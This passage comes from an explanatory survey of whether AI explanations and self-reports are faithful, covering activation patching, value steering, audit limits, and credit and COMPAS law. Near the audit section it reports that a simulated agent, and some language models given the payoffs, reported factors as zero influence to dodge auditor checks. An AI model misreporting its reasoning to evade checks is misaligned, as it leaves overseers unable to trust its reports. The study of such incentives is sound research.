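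Training accounts for much of the remaining difference, since the best scores come from models trained to give the same kind of report. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and advised against trusting self-explanations in general. The closest figures for an ordinary chatbot asked for its weights are the correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 that Plunkett and colleagues found for preferences they hadn't planted, before they trained the models to report weights, though common sense may account for part of even these correlations.

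## Evidence from inside the network

A self-report can be accurate even if the process it describes did not help produce the report, and comparing reports with choices can't rule that out. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the scorer with a separate safety bonus from the one without it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can learn more by changing one part of the computation while the model runs.

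### Swapping internal states

The standard way to do this is *activation patching*. As a language model processes a prompt, each part of the network produces a list of numbers, its activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
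2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the one saved from the Louvre prompt.
4. Measure how far the preference moves towards "Paris", then repeat for the other parts.

A common measure is the logit difference D, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the swap had the same effect as changing the whole prompt:

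effect = (D after the swap − D for Colosseum) / (D for Louvre − D for Colosseum)

If D is −4 for the Colosseum, 4 for the Louvre and −2 after the swap, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25.

Replacing an activation tests the computation more directly than an input score does, because the prompt stays the same and only one internal step changes. In the scorer with a separate safety bonus, an experimenter could swap the bonus alone and watch the total change, but the other scorer has no such step to swap. The replacement activation also comes from a real prompt, although the model may never produce it together with the surrounding activations on its own.

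The result of a swap depends on its direction. If either signal can sound the alarm, copying one "on" signal into a run where both are off sounds it, but copying one "off" signal into a run where both are on changes nothing. If the alarm needs both signals, the first swap changes nothing and the second silences it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that whether a part is sufficient for an output is generally unrelated to whether it is necessary.

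Real networks also contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads (parts that move information between words) that take over when an experimenter disables another head. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so if a head raised an answer's score by 1, disabling it would have made it seem to raise the score by only 0.3.

### Choices that affect the result

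Patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. Swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal where the model handles the person, but not where it determines that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country. Swapping between two medical dilemmas that involve patient autonomy to the same degree could miss the parts that handle autonomy, even if autonomy weighs heavily in the model's decision.

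Some experimenters replace an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

The results also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt. An influential earlier study added random noise to the words naming a landmark or other subject, then restored activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. It concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, replacing the subject with a different one instead of adding noise. Noise produced a peak in those layers two to five times higher than the effect measured with the swap, which showed no clear peak there. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by putting it in states it never normally reaches.

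Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of measure affects which parts of a network seem important. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to push against the right answer in a task about who receives an object. When they swapped names in the prompt, they detected both heads using the logit difference, but only one using the answer's probability. A probability already close to zero has little room to fall, so this measure can miss parts that would lower it.

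Finally, effects measured one part at a time are a good guide to larger changes only if each effect stays about the same when other parts change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that ordinary patching generally can't test this. They tested it on two connected heads in GPT-2 small by measuring the later head's effect with and without a change to the earlier one. They set the later head's output so that it couldn't react to the change. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption therefore held well for this pair, though they call the result exploratory.

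### Approximating the swap with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, which is too slow for a thorough search of a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from the output's slope with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation)

An activation is a list of numbers, so the estimate multiplies the change in each number by the output's slope with respect to that number, then adds up the products. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the activation is a single number, the output is its square, and a swap lowers the number from 1 to 0. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is −2, but the output falls by only 1.

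Such errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the true effects. *AtP* (2024) traced many missed parts to attention weights close to 0 or 1, where a small nudge changes almost nothing but a full swap can change a lot.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated effects with the effects measured by real swaps for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important parts, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, the estimates ranked one attention head 27th when its true rank was 7th.

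Their correction adds a term for how quickly the slope itself changes. In the squared example, this term is +1, which gives the right answer of −1. The correction moved the misranked head up to 12th. But on one task with Pythia-410M, a small open model, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the swap was too large for a single correction. Splitting the swap into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. An auditor can reasonably use the estimates to make a shortlist, but should then confirm it with real swaps.

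### Learning a ranking of parts

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for a ranking whose top parts work well together, whether someone keeps ten of them or a thousand. It scores the parts together instead of one at a time, and every part starts with the same score. In each round of training, the method draws a random number k, lets roughly the k highest-scoring parts work normally, and pushes the rest towards their activations on a comparison prompt. It then adjusts the scores to improve a measure the user has chosen. The method is named after Russian dolls because the sets of top parts fit inside each other. After a single round, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients.

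The method leads a public benchmark for finding important parts, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the selected parts reproduce, averaged over sets of different sizes. Parts that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts produce a much stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does, probably because the ranking leaves out parts that weaken that preference.

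Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure, which checks only whether the selected parts still favour the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. On this second measure, their standard method scored higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of parts and slightly lower for others.

They also argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the user chooses what the ranking should achieve. But the ranking is then faithful only to that choice. Training it to maximise a preference identifies the parts that would produce the answer most strongly, which may not be the parts that decided it in the full model.

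### Whether choices and reports share a cause

These methods can also help test self-reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau distinguish a report's accuracy from its *grounding*, which means that the process the report describes caused the report. A model that learned Macbeth's choices separately from the correct statements about them would give accurate but ungrounded reports.

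They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters with planted preferences, without training it to report those preferences. They then compared two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

| Correlation | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Inferred weights and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

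The model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights accurately, so good choices are not evidence that a model's reports are accurate.

To find out what had changed inside, the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from successive layers. In the late checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network. Another experiment suggests that the location of these layers matters. A 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when fine-tuning could change all 40 of its layers, but much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 could change. The researchers speculate that preferences have to be stored early enough for the later layers to turn them into words.

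They then tested whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the network. For each new character, they trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on top of each checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately. They used multi-step attribution patching to score each part of an adapter once for choosing and once for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no similarity, was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not.

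Since these scores are estimates, the researchers also checked them by switching on only the parts that scored highest for one task and testing the adapter on the other. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect. The gap in similarity also depended on the number of steps in the estimate. With a single step it was only 0.06 and could have been chance, while with four or more it was between 0.26 and 0.31.

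This is some of the most direct evidence so far that a reported weight can come from the same source as the choice. However, every faithful adapter was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints may explain part of the gap. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and accurate reporting was 0.197, barely distinguishable from zero. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped, so an adapter's score isn't enough to tell whether its reports are faithful.

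The setting is also narrow. The planted preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, and the main comparison covered adapters rather than whole models. The choices and reports came from separate conversations, as in Plunkett and colleagues' study, so the results concern general weights rather than what decided a particular case.

### Training models to predict the effects of swaps

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internals. They ran patching experiments, which swap some of a model's internal activations for others, on Qwen3-8B with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict whether each swap would change the answer and, if so, to what. For comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. In a second task,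 the models predicted what would happen if a hint were missing from a multiple-choice question.

| Model making the predictions | Swaps predicted exactly | Hint removals predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but the advantage may come from similarity rather than anything like self-observation. The trained model receives the swapped-in activation as part of its input, and it should interpret that activation more easily if its internals resemble those of the model that produced it. In a related task, models described what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1 out of 100, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2.

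The best model was still wrong about more than a third of the swaps. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, people must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods, such as real interventions. The descriptions are therefore more useful for deciding which experiments to run than for replacing them.

### Reading a value and changing it

Researchers who apply these methods to stated principles may be able to read from a model's activations which value a response favours. They may also be able to change the response by changing those activations. Neither result would show that the value drove a particular decision.

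Che and Wu (2026) provide evidence on the first two in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, asking how to knock down a wasp nest without professional help sets helpfulness against harmlessness. They also told the model which value should come first. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 100, how well the response preserved each value.

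For each pair of values, Che and Wu found the direction in the activations that best predicted which value the response favoured. They summarised these directions with a single shared axis and gave each value i a position λᵢ on it. For values i and j, the prediction is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · z

where z is how far the activation lies along the axis. A higher m means that the response is more likely to favour value i. The formula also works for pairs with no scored responses. The positions of honesty and privacy, for example, can come from conflicts between each of them and other values.

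The positions show how to read the axis for a given pair, but the prediction also depends on z, which changes with every response. Although the positions look like weights, they don't measure how much the model prioritizes each value.

Che and Wu measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen response that broke the priority instruction above one that followed it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For pairs without scored responses, the average was between 0.69 and 0.81 across five models. These predictions used activations from the whole response, when the model had already written its answer to the conflict. The results therefore show that the activations reflect the outcome, but not that it could have been predicted in advance.

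A separate test used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the words of the prompt. This test did use scored responses for the pair in question. It was also made easier by combining cases with opposite instructions, because knowing only which value the instruction favoured was enough for an AUROC of about 0.7. Still, the activations contained information about the coming trade-off that the simple text classifier did not capture.

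To test whether changing the activations would change behaviour, Che and Wu gave Qwen2.5-7B requests with no priority instruction and fixed the activation's position along a direction at one layer, first low and then high. Across eight pairs of values, moving from low to high shifted the judged difference between the two values by an average of 42.8 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. The directions came only from other pairs. Directions fitted to the pair itself produced a shift of 59.0 points, and random directions produced a shift of 3.2.

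The shift is large but may not be specific to the named values. In a related test, a direction fitted to one pair of values moved a different pair by more than 10 points in 86% of 90 comparisons. The directions share an axis that mainly separates helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy and harmlessness. Steering a model towards privacy may therefore largely make it more cautious. That would do little to help an auditor tell whether the model withheld an address to protect someone's privacy or to prevent harm.

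These results also don't show that the value drove an ordinary decision, because the researchers chose the activation's position and held it there throughout the response. The model might never reach such a state on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that changes along learned directions can produce effects that don't occur when an experimenter swaps in a complete natural activation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier work in which a patch changed a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Che and Wu acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism the model itself uses.

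A better test would start from a real decision, such as a refusal to share an address. The experimenter would replace the relevant activation with the value it has on a matched request where privacy isn't at stake, change nothing else, and see whether the model still refuses. If the model shares the address, the refusal depended on that activation. If it still refuses, concern about privacy and concern about harm may each have been enough to cause the refusal, so the experimenter would have to remove them separately and together.

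## What an auditor can establish from explanations

Someone with full access to a model can replace one activation and rerun the decision. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a consultancy or a group of rejected applicants, usually has much less access, and often has only a file of decisions with the audited company's explanation of each. The company chose the explanation method and the baseline, and may also have chosen which cases to include. It may have an interest in what the explanations show.

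### Explanations from an opposing party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations can't serve the people affected by a decision when the context is adversarial. They call a context cooperative if the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug a model. It is adversarial if their interests conflict, as when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant who may contest it. The bank has little incentive to give a revealing explanation, and it can avoid giving one without lying by choosing among many explanations that are each correct by some standard method.

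The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show how much each choice can affect the explanation. For one person in a dataset about income, SHAP gave a high score to the first of 12 features, while another method gave its highest score to the ninth. For each applicant in a German credit dataset, any of more than 100 different changes would have reversed the decision, and a bank could truthfully report any of them.

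Changing the reference data can reverse the ranking of two factors, as changing the baseline did for safety and helpfulness in the reply scorer. A lender might find that debt was the main reason for a refusal when it compares the applicant with all applicants, but that income was the main reason when it compares that applicant only with approved applicants.

Both answers about the refused applicant are correct once someone has specified the comparison, so Bordt and colleagues go too far in concluding that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. The problem is that the lender can specify the comparison after seeing the answers.

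Even when the comparison is fixed, the lender can still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Both rankings may be faithful, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But a lender with several equally accurate models could deploy the one with the most convenient explanations.

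Researchers have deliberately produced harmless-looking explanations for models that discriminate, according to Popoola and Sheppard's survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

In cooperative settings, explanations are just as ambiguous but do less harm. A developer can try several methods and has no reason to hide the most alarming result. If an explanation suggests that a reward model favours padding, the developer can retrain the model and measure the improvement, as He and colleagues did. A wrong explanation mostly wastes time. But in the tests with blurred backgrounds and visible tags, explanations failed to reveal faults that weren't already known, even to people looking for them in good faith.

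### When methods disagree

An auditor who can run the model might try several explanation methods instead of relying on the company's choice, but the results will often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. Most of them cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought that the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

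Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that are also in the same position. If one explanation ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and postcode highest, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

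They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods:

- For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored pixels.

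Some of this disagreement arises because the methods estimate different quantities, not because any of them is faulty. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Roughly, the first group estimates weights and the second estimates contributions, so they should differ when a feature with a large weight is close to its baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

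Newer measurements show that the amount of disagreement depends on what the auditor needs to know. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. The paper warns that averaging two such rankings doesn't produce a consensus. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of grouping age into bands instead of giving it as a number. In some tests, this changed SHAP scores substantially for up to 94% of cases without changing the predicted class. The order of the features barely changed, so an auditor could still say which feature came first, but not how much age mattered.

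Practitioners have no agreed way to resolve these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is especially risky in an audit, because someone who expects a model to rely on past offences may reject the one explanation that correctly shows it relying on race.

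Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find groups of cases where different explanation methods agree, so that an auditor wouldn't have to choose between them. But methods can agree and still leave out what the auditor needs, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do when they give the same scores to the two alarms described earlier.

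### Checking explanations against other decisions

An auditor can check some explanations against other cases in the file. An *anchor* is a rule that should predict the model's decision for nearly everyone it covers, such as "the lender refuses applicants with debts over £20,000 and incomes under £30,000". If the file contains 200 such applicants and the lender approved 80 of them, the rule is wrong.

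In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many cases this check needs. They treat an explanation as a region around a case, plus a simple rule that should match the model's decisions in that region. LIME and gradient methods also fit if we read their scores as a linear rule for nearby cases. The auditor receives n random cases with their decisions and explanations, and can't ask about any others. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a set share of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate what share of the explanations are bad.

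The difficulty depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant in a million, a file of 100,000 will usually contain nobody from it except the applicant who received the explanation. The auditor then has a rule but no cases to test it on. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations that will defeat it at least a third of the time if

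n ≤ 1 / (2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

Here ε is the larger of two margins of error the auditor allows, and it must be below 1/48. When ε is very small, halving the smallest region roughly doubles this number.

Regions can become tiny as the number of features grows. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. The table applies the bound to regions of that size, with ε = 0.01.

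| Features | Share of population in the region | Number of cases that may be too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2 billion |

The four cases in the first row show how loose the bound is, since nobody would expect to audit a lender with so few. At 30 features, even this loose bound requires far more cases than any real file contains. These are worst-case figures, and a particular lender's explanations may be much easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so anchors that each cover a good share of applicants are much more practical to audit. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper, supports the negative result for anchors that cover very small regions.

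SHAP is outside this framework because its scores don't come with a region or a rule. Without either, the scores predict nothing about other applicants, so an auditor can't use the check to show that they are wrong.

An anchor that passes may still name the wrong factor, such as income when the lender uses only postcodes and the two go together.

### What other evidence can add

The bound applies to an auditor who can only examine the cases they receive. Other arrangements give auditors more evidence, and each lets them answer a different question.

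| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Method and baseline fixed in advance | The company didn't choose them after seeing the results | Whether the company chose the model for its explanations |
| Auditor's own queries | How the answers change when the auditor changes chosen facts | Whether customers get the same answers |
| Private data with known outcomes | Whether the answers are plausible for this task | What produced the answers |
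| Access to code, data and internals | Which inputs and internal steps affected a decision | Whether the company uses the same model for its customers |
| Cryptographic proof | The declared model and method produced the decision and explanation | Whether the explanation is faithful |

A regulator that fixes an explanation method in advance has to specify the method's assumptions as well as its name. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind feature scores, such as the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, and which altered inputs count as nearby. Their checklist is for researchers, but a regulator could require a company to declare the same details before an audit.

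The auditor's own tests need similar care. Shanklin and colleagues divide a test of faithfulness into three choices: which comparisons to make, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide each choice. For example, if applicants will use an explanation to decide which debts to repay, the test should include changes to debt.

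If an auditor can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the company's explanations and testing the decisions directly. If the auditor submits 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's stated sex, and both applications in every pair get the same decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing the stated sex would alter fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on such applications. This test does not show whether decisions depend on postcodes or other facts that may stand in for sex.

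Queries also let an auditor test regions that contain few real applicants. By submitting 1,000 invented but realistic applicants from a region, the auditor can estimate how often the region's rule is wrong to within about three percentage points. The difficulty is making the invented applicants realistic.

Explanations may still help an auditor decide what to test, since checking every combination of features is impossible. But if the auditor checks only the factors that an explanation names, the explanation's author has a reason to leave some out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive for language models that report how much each factor influenced their answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor changes a factor a few times, records how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between that frequency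 and the reported influence.

Even a truthful report can incur a penalty. If changing a factor alters the answer half the time, three trials can only give a frequency of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.083 when checked. If the auditor allocates checks in proportion to reported importance, they never check a factor reported as 0, so it incurs no penalty.

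In a simulation, an agent that maximised its expected score reported 36.9% of factors as 0 to avoid the auditor's checks. When the auditor spread 10% of the checks evenly over all factors, regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models overwhelmingly chose to suppress factors when the prompt listed the payoffs, but adapted much less when they had to work out the incentive themselves, which a company under audit has more reason to do.

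An auditor's queries are less useful if the company answers them differently from its customers' queries. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators usually have to announce audits in advance. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it.

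Their remedy is for the auditor to use independent knowledge of the task, such as records of who repaid past loans. An honest lender's answers should fit these records reasonably well, while the answers of a lender that changes them to make approval rates look equal may fit noticeably worse. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the lender knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, because it can then choose answers that are both plausible and apparently fair. So the auditor must keep the records private.

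Even private records don't always help an auditor detect a lender that changes its answers to equalise approval rates. In one geometric model, the chance of detection is zero if the records already imply equal approval rates, because equalising the answers doesn't move them away from the records. The chance rises as the gap between approval rates in the records grows relative to the mismatch between answers and records that the auditor tolerates.

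*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit in which the company commits to a database and the auditor retrieves entries without revealing which ones. The company therefore can't tailor its answers to the auditor's questions.

An auditor with access to the code, training data and model internals can check that the company implemented its explanation method properly, retrain the model with other settings, or replace activations. Bordt and colleagues caution that an auditor would still struggle to argue that a well-performing model was an inappropriate choice, even if that choice affects the explanations. A small audit team may also lack the resources to examine a large company's system.

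Cryptography can establish some facts without giving the auditor access to a model's weights. In *ExpProof* (2025), a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the company from changing them later without detection. For each decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the output and that the explanation is a valid LIME explanation under the publicly declared settings. The proof shows this without revealing the weights. The company also commits in advance to the random numbers that LIME uses, so it can't keep rerunning the method until it gets an explanation it likes.

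An explanation can come with a valid proof and still be uninformative. A company could prove that it correctly computed LIME's scores for the first alarm, and the recipient still wouldn't know that the alarm keeps sounding when one signal switches off.

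## Explanations in credit, sentencing and the law

Lenders and credit agencies already have to explain decisions to people who will never see the model. Those people usually can't check the explanation against the model's computation, so they depend on the legal standard for explanations. A law can require an explanation to be intelligible, faithful to the computation, or both.

### Reasons for refusing credit

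The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This requires only limited faithfulness to how the decision was made. As *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains, the notice must name a specific feature the lender considered, but needn't state how or why it counted against the applicant.

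Lenders often use *reason codes*, which stand for standard phrases such as "amount owed on accounts is too high". To get these from SHAP scores or a points-based scorecard, the lender picks a reference group and works out how far each factor lowered the applicant's score relative to that group. It then reports the phrases for the few factors that lowered the score most. If several features overlap, the lender also has to decide whether to combine them. For example, three debt features that each lowered the score by 6 points would rank above a missed payment that lowered it by 10 if they were combined, but below it if they were listed separately.

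Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for four factors, the pass mark is 155, and an applicant scores 120. The shortfall on each factor is the comparison group's average minus the applicant's points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, barely approved | Shortfall |
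|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 25 | 65 | 5 |
| Debt | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 175 | 55 | 160 | 40 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces payment history and length of credit history, while the second produces debt and recent applications. The lists don't overlap, though both follow exactly from the scorecard. They differ because barely approved applicants tend to have weaker payment records than the average applicant but lower debts, so this applicant's debts stand out more beside theirs. If the lender listed all four reasons, the two lists would differ only in order.

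An applicant who wants to try again might wait and pay on time if given one list, but pay off debt if given the other. Neither list shows how much improvement would be enough. If the applicant matched the barely approved group on debt and recent applications, their score would rise to 150, and the lender would still refuse them.

### Testing explanation tools on lending models

A lender knows a scorecard's points exactly, but must rely on a tool to estimate each factor's effect in a more complex model. The research organisation FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test whether such tools can help lenders meet their legal duties. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the project applied tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools, including SHAP, to a range of lending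 models. A shorter paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, lists the three properties the researchers evaluated: fidelity, consistency and usability.

Researchers had not planted a known cause in these models, unlike those in the watermark experiments. FinRegLab's (2023) overview of the findings nevertheless concludes that researchers can evaluate tools systematically without knowing the true explanation, and that some tools can reliably identify features that matter for various regulatory purposes, even in complex models.

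This finding is more encouraging than many results for images and text, perhaps partly because lending models use meaningful features such as debt and payment history. But it covers only some tools, so a lender can't assume its own tool is reliable without testing it.

### The withdrawn US guidance

In the first of two circulars on complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this applied even if the model was so complex that the lender couldn't accurately identify the reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less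 interpretable models.

In the second circular, CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the regulator's sample forms when those reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the real ones. For example, a lender that refused someone because of their spending patterns couldn't tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest item on the form.

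The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Another law firm summary, WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, refers to more than one withdrawn item on refusals based on AI or complex models, which suggests that the 2023 circular was withdrawn too. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the agency's head, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". In the meantime, the agency was not to enforce the guidance or rely on it.

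The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give accurate principal reasons, because the withdrawn circulars only interpreted existing law. Withdrawing them removed the regulator's explicit position that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so, along with its warning about unvalidated post hoc explanations.

### COMPAS and the weight of race

Defendants have had less information about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin used in an example of a misleading explanation. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe, which made COMPAS, based the scores on 137 questions, none of which asked about race, but kept the calculations secret.

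ProPublica's journalists therefore analysed COMPAS scores from outside, using data from Broward County, Florida. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score, in a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. For the score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

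Race isn't an input to COMPAS, so such a result can't be the weight that COMPAS gives to race. At most, it could show that COMPAS relies on other answers that stand in for race. Rudin objects that it doesn't show even that, because the regression handled age incorrectly, and *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) sets out the evidence for this objection.

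They began with the company's own documentation, which describes the score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight. Apart from age and age at first arrest, every factor should only raise the score. The lowest scores at each age should then belong to people with no criminal history before their current offence, and should show the effect of age alone. With a fixed weight, these scores would change by the same amount with each year of age, but they fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.033 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. If this reconstruction is right, the published description of the formula was misleading too.

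ProPublica's regression put defendants into three broad age groups and treated everyone in a group as the same age. Rudin and colleagues estimate that an 18-year-old's violence score is about 0.9 points higher than an otherwise identical 24-year-old's. A regression that puts both in one group has to attribute that difference to something other than age. If Black defendants in the group are younger on average, it will attribute some of the difference to race.

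Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large effect of race. They then subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Although adding race reduced the typical error by about 2% to 3% in all eight of their comparisons, they concluded that it didn't improve the predictions, and that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known.

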